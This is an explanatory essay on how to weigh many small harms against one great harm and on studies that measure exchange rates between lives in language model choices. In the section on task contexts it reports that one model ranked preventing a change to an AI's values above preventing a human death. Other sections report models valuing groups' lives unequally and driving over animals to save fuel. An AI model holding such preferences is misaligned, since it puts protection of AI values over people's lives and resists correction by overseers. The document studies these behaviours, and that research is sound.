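Collecting more answers from each person can also help. If a question splits people 50–50, one answer from each person can't show whether everyone is indifferent or two halves of the population strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. A developer could then choose a rule that sums welfare, one that favors the worst off, or something in between. In the policy example, the developer would still need a reason to count a unit of one person's welfare as equal to a unit of another's.

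## Many small harms against one great harm

If a system adds up welfare across people and gives each unit equal weight, enough small losses will outweigh any large one. Philosophers often test this idea with headaches. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) imagines a public health manager who can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or spare some number of people a mild headache lasting a day. The question is whether there is any number of headaches for which the manager should let the young adult die.

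In a system that adds up fixed weights, enough headaches outweigh a death. If a death has weight D and a headache has weight h, the headaches are worse in total once there are more than D/h of them. Suppose the system counts in disability-adjusted life-years, the death takes away 50 years of life, and a day with a headache has a disability weight of 0.04. Fifty years is 18,250 days, so the death is as bad as 18,250/0.04 = 456,250 day-long headaches. A headache weight a hundred times smaller raises the number to about 46 million, but any weight above zero still gives a finite number.

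### A total with a ceiling

A scalar utility doesn't have to be a sum. As in the earlier formula for deaths and broken limbs, the total for the lesser harm can have a ceiling. Suppose each death has a badness of 100, and n headaches together have a badness of

H(n) = 50n / (n + 1,000,000)

A million headaches then have a badness of 25 and a billion have 49.95. The total never reaches 50, so no number of headaches is as bad as a death. But a system that used this formula would accept a 49% chance of killing someone to spare a billion people a headache.

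The drawback is that a headache counts for less when other people already have one. The first headache adds 0.00005 to the total. Once a billion people have headaches, another million add about the same amount, although each hurts as much as the first. If a sprained ankle has a badness of 0.001, it is less bad than 100 headaches when nobody else has one, but worse than a million extra headaches when a billion people already do. A dispatch system would therefore need to know how many people in other cities had headaches before deciding whether to treat a sprained ankle.

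If the system ignored other cities and counted only the headaches at stake in each decision, it might take the 49% gamble ten times, for ten different groups of a billion people, and expect to cause about five deaths. If it considered the ten gambles together, the ten billion headaches would still have a badness below 50, less than that of a single death.

### Do the numbers count?

Voorhoeve also asks whether enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh the death. The two questions separate the main views, and Voorhoeve reports how 532 people answered them in an online survey:

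| Can enough paraplegias outweigh a death? | Can enough headaches? | View | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Full aggregation | 4.1% |
| Yes | No | Limited aggregation | 63.9% |
| No | No | Always help whoever is worst off | 31.2% |
| No | Yes | | 0.8% |

Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Voorhoeve acknowledges that people interested in the topic were probably overrepresented.

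In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends full aggregation and argues that most people already accept something similar about speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, but few people think the country is obliged to adopt one. Norcross argues that it makes no moral difference that nobody can tell which victims a lower limit would have saved, because a governor who bombs a city after a disaster has still killed the survivors, even if the bombing makes it impossible to find out who they were.

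More importantly, the drivers who save time also run the risk, so each of them may think the trade-off worthwhile. The patient with appendicitis gets nothing from other people's headache relief. But before anyone falls ill, a health budget looks more like a speed limit, since everyone has a small chance of appendicitis and a large chance of headaches.

*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) argues that the number of people harmed doesn't matter, even when each person faces the same harm. In its example, six people will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each person a 50% chance of survival, even if the choice were between one person and fifty. He argues that when five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as one death. Likewise, many people's minor headaches don't give anyone a migraine: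 "Suffering is not additive in this way."

A total of harms can measure how much reason we have to help, even though Taurek is right that nobody feels the total. Refusing to add harms leads to tossing a coin between saving one life and saving fifty, which seems a serious drawback.

Limited aggregation is the view that the number of people harmed matters only when the harms are close enough in size. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) quotes a passage in which T. M. Scanlon holds that we should consider how many people suffer the lesser harm only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. F. M. Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities similarly excludes some small gains and losses when other people have much more at stake.

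*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) turns the idea into a procedure called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to be helped is stronger the more they would gain from the help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The procedure adds up the strengths of the relevant claims that each option satisfies and chooses the option with the largest total.

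Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking whether people could permissibly put their own claim ahead of a stranger's. Someone may use their own resources to avoid paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but they may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. This test gives a reason for distinguishing relevant claims from irrelevant ones, though people will disagree about where the line falls. Taurek thinks nobody has to give up an arm to save a stranger, while others think people should. Zhang (2024) also argues, in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, that moral reasoning focused on individuals supports counting numbers in some trade-offs but not others.

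### Penalties and weighted risks

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a measure of harm with AI decisions in mind. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than both a default level of utility and an outcome they could otherwise have had. The amount of harm is the shortfall from the lower of those two. Beckers and colleagues point out that if we simply add up these amounts, the total harm from enough headaches will exceed the harm of a premature death.

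One proposal is to add a penalty, α, when the average harm to a protected group exceeds the average harm to everyone by more than a set amount, β. Developers list the protected groups in advance, and the list can include every group of up to five people. A single death can therefore trigger the penalty, while headaches spread over millions of people may not.

A fixed penalty only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh a death. If a death counts as 1,000,000, a headache as 1 and the penalty as 10,000,000, that number is just over 11 million. Beckers and colleagues note that α can be large enough to guarantee that a policy harming no protected group wins, but how large it must be depends on how many people could get headaches.

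The penalty also has no effect when both options incur it. Suppose one of the people with headaches would also lose a finger, and this harm is large enough to trigger the penalty. Then α applies to both sides, and a million headaches again outweigh the death.

Beckers and colleagues also reply to an argument about risk in Norcross's *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998). Norcross thinks most people would accept two judgments. It is worse for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of dying than for one person to die. It is also worse for five million people each to have a moderate headache for a day than for each of them to run that risk. By transitivity, the headaches are worse than the death.

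The reply is that people have different risks in mind. They accept the risk of driving to buy headache medicine because driving is familiar and they treat its risk as practically zero. They fear the same risk from poisonous gas and give it too much weight. If people weigh the two risks differently, their two judgments no longer form a chain.

This plausibly explains why people make both judgments, but is a poor reason to build the weights into an AI system. Each scenario has five expected deaths, and a system that treated a one in a million risk as zero would ignore them, as a ceiling on risk does.

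### From death to headaches in small steps

Norcross's main argument for full aggregation, often called a spectrum argument, doesn't rely on weights. It uses a chain of harms, such as death, mutilation, a broken leg, a sprained ankle and a mild headache, and has three premises:

1. For any number of people suffering one harm in the chain, some larger number suffering the next harm is worse.
2. The chain has a finite number of steps.
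3. "Worse than" is transitive.

For example, ten mutilations might be worse than one death, 1,000 broken legs worse than ten mutilations, 100,000 sprained ankles worse than the broken legs, and ten million headaches worse than the sprains. By transitivity, ten million headaches would then be worse than one death. To block the argument at the first step, we would have to say that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds impossible to believe.

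The conclusion follows in an ordinal representation as well as a scalar one, because the argument doesn't use a unit, a zero or the size of any difference. Any transitive ranking that contains all the steps also contains the conclusion. A partial ranking can avoid it by leaving one of the steps unranked, but then it doesn't imply that letting enough headaches outweigh a death is wrong. Norcross notes that if an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, we may kill one person to prevent headaches that are incomparable with the death. If an act must instead be at least as good as every alternative, both killing and not killing are wrong.

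A scalar with a ceiling allows a better reply, because we can reject the first premise without saying that one sprained ankle is worse than any number of headaches. Suppose n sprained ankles have a badness of 80n/(n + 80,000). Then 21 headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, but 140,000 sprained ankles have a badness of about 51, which no number of headaches can match. To reach Norcross's premise, we would have to replace each ankle with 21 headaches and assume that every replacement makes things worse, however many headaches there already are. With the ceiling, that assumption is false.

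Larry Temkin suggested a similar ceiling for pain within one life, with a hangnail scoring at most 1, however long it lasts, and two years of torture scoring about 7. Norcross replies that if every step from torture to hangnail makes the life worse, the score must keep rising above 7, so it can never fall to 1. This is a fair objection to Temkin, who accepts that every step makes the life worse and gives up transitivity. Someone who keeps transitivity can use the ceiling to deny that every step makes the life worse.

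Giving up transitivity allows cycles like the dispatcher's among plans P, Q and R. Norcross imagines a trolley driver with three buttons. One would cause a death, another a million broken legs and the third ten billion headaches, and doing nothing would cause all three harms. If the legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the legs and the death worse than the headaches, then whichever button the driver presses, another would have been better.

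A defender of full aggregation can also question our reaction to the conclusion. In Temkin's example, the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long at each step, ending with a hangnail that lasts more than 32 million years. In a life that long, two years of torture take up the same share as 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. Norcross doubts that our intuitions about such lives are reliable. Our intuitions about ten billion headaches may be no more reliable, though this doubt also weakens our confidence in any step of the chain that involves huge numbers.

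### Choices that depend on the other options

Limited aggregation escapes the spectrum argument because it doesn't give options a fixed order. Take one person facing death, ten facing severe impairment and a hundred facing mild impairment, as in an example from Tomlin. Suppose the strengths of their claims are 100, 20 and 3, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Aggregate Relevant Claims then chooses as follows:

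| Groups that the system could help | Relevant totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One facing death, ten severe | 100, 200 | Ten severe |
| Ten severe, a hundred mild | 200, 300 | A hundred mild |
| One facing death, a hundred mild | 100, 0 | One facing death |
| All three | 100, 200, 0 | Ten severe |

The system helps the ten when all three groups need help, but helps the hundred instead if the dying person is no longer there. No scalar utility or full ranking can produce this pattern, because under either one, the best of three options is also the best of any pair that includes it. A crew on its way to the ten would have to turn around if it learned that the dying person had died.

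Kamm and Voorhoeve defend this behavior by arguing that it is disrespectful to leave someone to die in order to treat mild impairments, but not to treat the same impairments when nobody is dying. We can therefore describe treating the impairments as two different options, "help the hundred" and "help the hundred while someone dies". This preserves transitivity, but the ranking then needs a separate entry for an option whenever the situation changes its moral character.

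Tomlin finds these replies convincing but raises a harder problem for cases where people on the same side have claims of different strengths. A lifeboat crew is heading for the hundred people with mild impairments instead of the ten with severe ones when it learns that a dying person is with the hundred. If the strongest claim on either side sets the standard of relevance, the mild impairments stop counting. The death counts for 100 and the severe impairments together count for 200, so the crew must turn away from the dying person, which respect for that person can't justify.

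The system could instead compare each claim only with claims on the other side. Suppose one person faces death and ten face severe impairment, and the ten win by 200 to 100. Then 34 people with mild impairments join the dying person's side, and a billion join the other. The 34 count because a mild impairment is serious enough to weigh against a severe one, but the billion don't because it isn't serious enough to weigh against a death. The dying person's side now wins by 202 to 200, even though the other side gained far more people with the same impairments. Tomlin tries two other rules and finds similar problems with both.

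Mann's *The relevance view* defends limited aggregation against Tomlin's objections. Mann (2026) adds that supporters of limited aggregation must accept a "binary contrastive" account of moral reasons if the view is to give plausible guidance with more than two options. On this account, reasons favor one option over another instead of supporting an option on its own. This would justify the view's dependence on alternatives, but an AI system would still have to represent that dependence.

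### What a system would have to store

A system that uses a scalar with ceilings needs a ceiling for each kind of harm and a running count of the people who suffer it. It also needs a rule for which people to include, since counting the whole world instead of one city can reverse a decision.

Taurek's view requires a separate number for each person. In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) considers a choice among saving both Aaron and Alex, saving only Aaron, and saving only Betty. Taurek thinks saving Betty is neither better nor worse than either of the other options, though saving both Aaron and Alex is better than saving only Aaron. A single score per option can't represent this if equal scores mean that neither option is better. Muñoz gives each option a list of numbers, one each for Aaron, Alex and Betty: (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). One option is better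 than another only if its number is higher for someone and lower for nobody.

These lists produce a partial ranking, like the one for a death and two data leaks of slightly different sizes. They need a further rule for unequal harms, because Taurek would prevent a terrible harm to one person over a nuisance to another. Muñoz also describes a moderate version, in which one option ranks above another if its total is higher by a large enough margin. But if we extended that rule to unequal harms, enough headaches would again outweigh a death.

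For limited aggregation, a system has to store the strength of every person's claim under each option, the standard of relevance and the rule for mixed groups. It must recalculate the result whenever the available options change. It also needs a ratio scale, on which zero means that a person has nothing at stake, rather than just an interval scale, because the test of relevance uses ratios. If we add 20 to each strength in the table, a mild impairment rises from 3% of the strength of a death to 19%. It becomes relevant, and the claims of the hundred now outweigh the dying person's.

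Pairwise comparisons are also poor training data for such a system. If judges follow the first three rows of the table equally reliably, and each pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry model will give all three groups the same score. Developers would have to record every option available when a judge chose, and who would lose what under each one.

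## Exchange rates between lives measured in language models

Researchers have tried to work out exchange rates between lives from language models' answers to questions about whom to save. The best-known figure is from February 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also reported a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life.

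### From forced choices to a ratio

Mazeika and colleagues asked each model which of two described states of the world it would prefer, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. The researchers then used a Thurstone model to convert the choice frequencies into a score for each state.

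The researchers tested whether the scores also apply to lotteries. For a lottery such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, they estimated a score from the model's choices about the lottery itself and compared it with the average of the scores for $100 and for nothing. The two figures were closer in larger models. The same was true when a model had to judge the probabilities itself, as when one option was a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election and others were wins by particular candidates.

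This is some evidence that the scores of larger models work like an interval scale. But the errors shrank without disappearing, and how a model values an even chance of $100 is weak evidence of how it treats a 1 in 10,000 risk of death.

For the exchange rates, each outcome combined a number with a group, such as saving 600 Christians from terminal illness. Mazeika and colleagues scored each combination separately, then fitted a curve for each group X:

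U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the number of people, a_X is the slope and b_X is the score for one person. Groups whose scores strayed too far from their curve did not get an exchange rate. For the rest, the rate comes from the numbers of people at which two curves have the same score. If the American and Japanese curves share a slope a, the number of American lives that matches one Japanese life is

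N = exp((b_JP − b_US) / a)

### Small gaps and large ratios

The exponential makes the rate very sensitive to the scores. Suppose both slopes are 0.5. A gap of 1.15 between the curves then gives exp(2.3), or about 10 American lives per Japanese life, while a gap of 0.265 gives exp(0.53), or about 1.7. If every score has a standard deviation of 1, the model picks one Japanese person over one American 79% of the time with the larger gap and 57% of the time with the smaller one. A rate of 10 to 1 sounds like a different moral outlook from a rate of 1.7 to 1, although both models pick the Japanese person more often.

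The slope matters as much as the gap:

| Gap between the curves | Rate at slope 0.25 | Rate at slope 0.5 | Rate at slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 99 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.265 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

A flat curve means that the model's answers change little with the number of people. A model whose answers slightly favoured Japan, whatever the numbers, would have an infinite exchange rate, even though those answers did not come from weighing many American lives against one Japanese life. Haagsma and colleagues found that people's answers about health programmes can also be insensitive to numbers.

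At a slope of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the fit also implies that the model would save ten Americans over one American only 79% of the time. If the model would in fact save the ten nearly every time, the slope is too low for that comparison. Whether it is also too low for comparisons between countries depends on whether the noise is the same in both kinds of comparison. The same assumption of equal noise caused trouble for learned scores of harm.

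When the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. With slopes of 0.6 for Japan and 0.5 for the United States, and the same gap of 1.15, one Japanese life matches ten American lives, but 100 Japanese lives match about 2,500 American lives, or 25 for each Japanese life.

The logarithm also implies extreme caution about risk if the curve's values are treated as utilities in an expected utility calculation. Saving 100 people for certain would then be as good as an even chance of saving either one person or 10,000, although the gamble saves about 5,000 people on average. The curve may instead show only that a model tells 1,000 from 10,000 about as reliably as it tells 1 from 10.

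### Equal scores and ratios of scores

Despite these problems, an exchange rate read from two curves is ordinal. Like the rate of forty broken limbs to one death, it does not depend on a unit or zero point. Researchers can therefore check it without a curve by asking the model to choose between ten Americans and one Japanese person and seeing whether its answers split evenly.

The ratio of two scores is meaningful only if the scale has a meaningful zero. Suppose preventing a death scores 2 and receiving a million dollars scores 1, so the ratio is 2. Adding 1 to every score changes the ratio to 1.5, and adding 10 changes it to about 1.1, but the predicted choices stay the same.

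Ratios of weights avoid this problem. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes choices in which a model can keep tokens or give them up to deliver environmental benefits. Each token adds a fixed amount to utility, called its weight, and so does each environmental unit. The exchange rate is the weight of an environmental unit divided by the weight of a token. At a rate of two, the model is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one environmental unit. Moving the zero of the utility scale doesn't change the weights, because they measure increases in utility. Rescaling utility multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. But the method requires every extra unit of a good to add the same utility, which isn't true of lives under the logarithmic curves.

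### Making the alternatives explicit

Soon after *Utility Engineering* appeared, a reader reran some of its experiments with the published code and posted the results on a forum. The reader's main objection was that the question didn't make clear what would happen to the people in the option the model didn't choose. A model might treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the better news, instead of deciding who lives.

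The reader gave malaria as an example. News that somebody in Nigeria has survived malaria is plainly good, because the disease is common there. The same news about somebody in the United States is less welcome, because it suggests that malaria may be spreading there. Someone could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more.

In the reader's new version, each option stated both who would be saved and who would die. The differences between groups shrank sharply for GPT-4o:

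| Exchange rate in GPT-4o, 2025 | Original question | Explicit question |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The groups kept the same order under both wordings: Nigeria, Japan, then the United States, and Muslims, atheists, then Christians. This supports the ranking more than the magnitudes, but only weakly, because the reader doubted that a rate of 1.4 could be distinguished from 1 given the noise.

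The new rates don't show whether GPT-4o's preference for some nationalities weakened or its sensitivity to the number of lives increased, which a developer worried about discrimination would want to know. At a slope of 0.5, a rate of 6.2 requires a gap of 0.91. The rate would fall to 1.7 if the gap shrank to 0.265, or if the slope rose to 1.7 and the gap stayed the same.

Mazeika replied that the team had meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, and agreed that they should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other. A prompt that specifies this describes different states of the world, so Mazeika would not expect identical utilities. Mazeika also thought that the question about terminal illness already implied a choice between the groups, and that it avoided the malaria problem because people die of terminal illness everywhere. Mazeika said that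 adding that the people "would otherwise die" had not changed the magnitudes much.

The reader answered that *Utility Engineering* describes its results as the value of lives in different countries, which most people will take to mean the lives themselves. The reader seems right. A preference between pieces of news can be real without being a rule for deciding where to send ambulances.

Mazeika's most important reply was that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. Mazeika compared the original rates to quick, intuitive judgments and said that the models have no single utility function. The original rates are therefore a poor guide to a system that reasons at length, but they could still matter for one that has to answer immediately.

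The reader also noticed that the fitted scores sometimes put obvious pairs in the wrong order, such as by ranking $600,000 above $800,000. Mazeika attributed this to noise and to testing only some of the pairs, and said that testing every pair often put the amounts of money in the right order. Small errors like these don't matter much for a broad ranking, but the exponential can magnify them in an exchange rate.

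### When a model can call it a tie

The original experiment also gave models no way to say that two outcomes were equally good. Some models chose the same letter regardless of which outcome came first. On close pairs, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which helped the fitted scores predict other choices more accurately.

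*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave GPT-4o a neutral option in March 2025. The model consistently rated lives as equal regardless of nationality, so the earlier result did not replicate.

One explanation is that the forced choices magnified a slight preference that would not affect the model's answers if it could rate the options as equal. Another is that the model chooses the neutral answer because it is safe. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, even though its choices favor them.

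Asking a model to choose between unequal numbers of lives could help to show whether it weighs lives equally or avoids comparing them. A model that gives all lives equal weight should save ten Americans rather than one Japanese person, even when it can answer neutrally. Staying neutral there too means the model is declining to rank the options, much as the dispatcher did with a death and two leaks of slightly different sizes.

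### Newer models and other questions

In late 2025 a blogger applied a similar method to models newer than GPT-4o and found large differences between groups in most of them. GPT-5's answers implied nearly equal values for lives in most racial groups, but a value about a twentieth as large for white lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers implied that a white life was worth an eighth of a Black life, while Grok 4 Fast's implied roughly equal values by race and sex. The objections to the wording and to the exponential also apply to these results.

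In the blogger's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second lowest, although the two phrases describe much the same people. The scores therefore depend at least partly on the tone of the description. The largest rate, about 7,000 immigration officers to one undocumented immigrant, corresponds to a gap of 4.4 at a slope of 0.5.

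The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (2026), which shares some researchers with the earlier *Utility Engineering*, asks questions that don't involve numbers of lives. It covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It ranks countries by asking the models which country's growing influence they would welcome more and which country they trust more to be a force for good. The models give a brief reason with each choice, but their extended reasoning is turned off.

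The dashboard fits a Bradley–Terry model and converts the scores to Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means that the language model chooses one country over the other about 91% of the time, or at odds of ten to one. These odds don't imply that one country is worth ten times as much as the other, and they don't give an exchange rate between lives.

In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, a small test from November 2026, Fitoussi (2026) told models that they led a fictional country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. They could prevent this only with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never ordered the strike in 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American. It did so 3 times when they were Israeli, 13 when they were French, 26 when they were Russian, and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. It ordered the strike 21 times when they were from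 an invented country.

The model favored American civilians most in this test, whereas Americans ranked below Japanese and Nigerians in the GPT-4o experiments. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and questions differ, but they make it hard to claim that language models in general undervalue Americans. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5. Both sides always had 1,000 civilians at risk, so the test shows which civilians the model favored but gives no exchange rate. Varying one of the numbers until the model struck half the time would provide one.

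### The same outcomes in five tasks

Real requests to language models usually involve a task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, neutral condition, the models got only the question. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B-MoE, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and they could write some reasoning before choosing.

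The 50 outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing money, saving animals, stopping an AI's shutdown, and nuclear war. Every model compared every pair 20 times in each context, ten times with each outcome listed first. The rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. Even so, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts.

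Both figures can be true because the outcomes on the list are so varied. Nuclear war stays near the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's near the top in every task, and such extremes keep the overall correlation high. Among the outcomes about human life, the correlation averaged 0.88. For the two contexts that differed most, it averaged 0.71 and fell as low as 0.42 for Qwen.

Some of these changes in rank would matter a great deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing a change to an AI's values ranked above preventing a single death in six of the seven regions. The same was true in two regions for the video script and in none for the other three contexts.

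To measure magnitudes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's score by another's, ignored any minus sign, and compared the ratios across contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure is the average of the five models' medians, which ranged from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude. Between two contexts, the ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

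The correlation and the 2.47 figure aren't comparable, so they don't show that context changes magnitudes but not rankings. The correlation averages over the whole list, while the 2.47 figure compares the most extreme of five contexts, so noise alone would push it above 1.

The ratios also depend on which outcome is scored 0. Trhlik and colleagues used "no change" in every context, which is sensible but affects every ratio. Suppose preventing a death scores 3 in one region and 2 in another, a ratio of 1.5. If a new context raises the score of "no change" by 1.5 and changes no other score, resetting "no change" to 0 lowers the other two scores to 1.5 and 0.5. The ratio doubles to 3, although the model chooses which death to prevent exactly as before.

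A score close to zero can make a ratio very large, which may explain why the ratio for one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of more than 155 in Mistral Small 4. Even a stable ratio of 3 wouldn't mean that one death in the first region is as bad as three in the second, because every outcome about deaths involved a single death. Measuring that exchange rate would require varying the number of deaths in each context and finding the point where the model's choices split evenly.

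The results support a more limited preference for rankings. A developer can rely on a broad order, such as nuclear war ranking below losing money, more safely than on any ratio of scores. The order of similar outcomes is much less reliable, and decisions about whom to help often depend on that order.

### Trade-offs in action

Questionnaires may also fail to predict what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted score more than 60% of the time, but these choices were hypothetical. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted scores to outcomes such as saving 1,000 people from a named country, then told models that such an outcome would follow if they succeeded at a task. It reports a gap between the fitted scores and the models' behavior.

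*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that attaches a fuel penalty to avoiding harm to animals. A language model drives two tractors that bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it with no fuel penalty or go around it, which usually takes 2 units of fuel. Each tractor has enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. Hitting a rock uses up 10 units, and all nine models avoided almost every rock, so they understood the fuel penalties.

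One set of instructions said that the score would depend on the harvest, on teamwork and on the driver's morality, without defining morality. Another left morality out. The table shows how often each model drove over what was in its way:

| Model | Animals, with morality | Hay bales, with morality | Animals, without morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
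| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | not comparable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol went around the hay bales as reliably as it went around animals, so its low kill rate may reflect general caution. Most of the other models that spared animals flattened the bales, which suggests that they took detours specifically to spare the animals.

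Brazilek and colleagues also varied how much fuel it took to go around an animal. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when the detour took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8. They estimate that a 1% increase in the fuel needed raised the share of animals Claude killed by about half a percent, so quadrupling the fuel roughly doubles the share. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% of animals when the detour took 8 units.

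An exchange rate between fuel and an animal's life would be the amount of extra fuel at which a model is equally likely to take a detour or drive over the animal. Terra's rate in the same game depended heavily on whether it received the morality instruction. With the instruction, the rate was above 8 units. Without it, the rate was effectively zero, because Terra drove over every animal even though about a fifth of the detours used no extra fuel.

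Reasoning also affected the trade-off, which is consistent with Mazeika's reply about human lives. With the morality instruction, turning reasoning off raised Claude Haiku 4.5's kill rate from 4.5% to 94.3%, and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%. Without the instruction, reasoning made little difference, and Haiku drove over nearly every animal whether reasoning was on or off.

The ranking of animals was more consistent than the exchange rate. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, all nine would agree about four times in a thousand. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. If so, the ranking reflects the animals' economic value as well as the harm to them.

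Even instructions that don't mention animals can change the rate. The standard instructions include four points about how the tractor works. Removing them cut Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 18% to 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to 4%, while a block of irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. When the points were included, Gemini mostly justified its kills by citing the rule that driving over things is free. A dispatch system's instructions would mostly be operating rules like these, so developers would need to measure its exchange rates with the full instructions.

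## Whether language models rank harms consistently

The order in which a language model ranks harms may be more reliable than the exchange rates found between them, which change with the wording, the task and the instructions. An order requires weaker assumptions than a scale, but it still requires transitivity, so no ranking fits a model whose choices form a cycle.

### Testing transitivity when choices vary

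A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so one cycle of answers could be an accident. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a claim of intransitive preferences requires evidence beyond reasonable doubt. Researchers therefore test the probabilities of choices. Write P(x, y) for the probability that a model judges x worse than y. There are three common tests:

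- **Majority order:** some ranking agrees with at least half of the choices on every pair.
- **Near-certain order:** some ranking agrees with at least 90% of the choices on every pair.
- **Mixture of orders:** the probabilities are what we would see if the model drew a ranking at random each time, with fixed chances, and followed it.

A mixture limits how far the probabilities can diverge. If 90% of the rankings put x above y and 90% put y above z, at most 20% can break either link, so at least 80% put x above z. In general,

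P(x, z) ≥ P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1

For up to five options, a mixture exists whenever this holds for every three of them. Larger sets need further conditions.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that choices can pass the majority test and fail the mixture test, or the reverse. Suppose a model always judges a death worse than a broken limb and a broken limb worse than a leak, but judges the death worse than the leak only 90% of the time. Its choices nearly always follow one order, so they pass the majority test. They fail the mixture test because every ranking the model draws would have to put the death above the leak. If the three probabilities are instead 60%, 60% and 40%, the majorities form a cycle, but a mixture fits. The model could draw the order death, limb, leak 40% of the time and each of these orders 20% of the time: limb, leak, death;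 leak, death, limb; and leak, limb, death.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested whether AI systems' choices are transitive, and Wasson and colleagues extended this work to moral judgments. They used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong: violations of physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The descriptions at the highest severity level include a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a man stopping his wife from leaving home (liberty) and an American ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

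Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two violations was morally worse. They presented all 21 pairs of seven violations at six severity levels and in both orders, giving 12 choice sets of 21 pairs for each model. They recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer, rather than collecting repeated answers.

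| Model | Majority order | Near-certain order | Mixture | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 | 2 of 420 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 | 39 of 2,100 |

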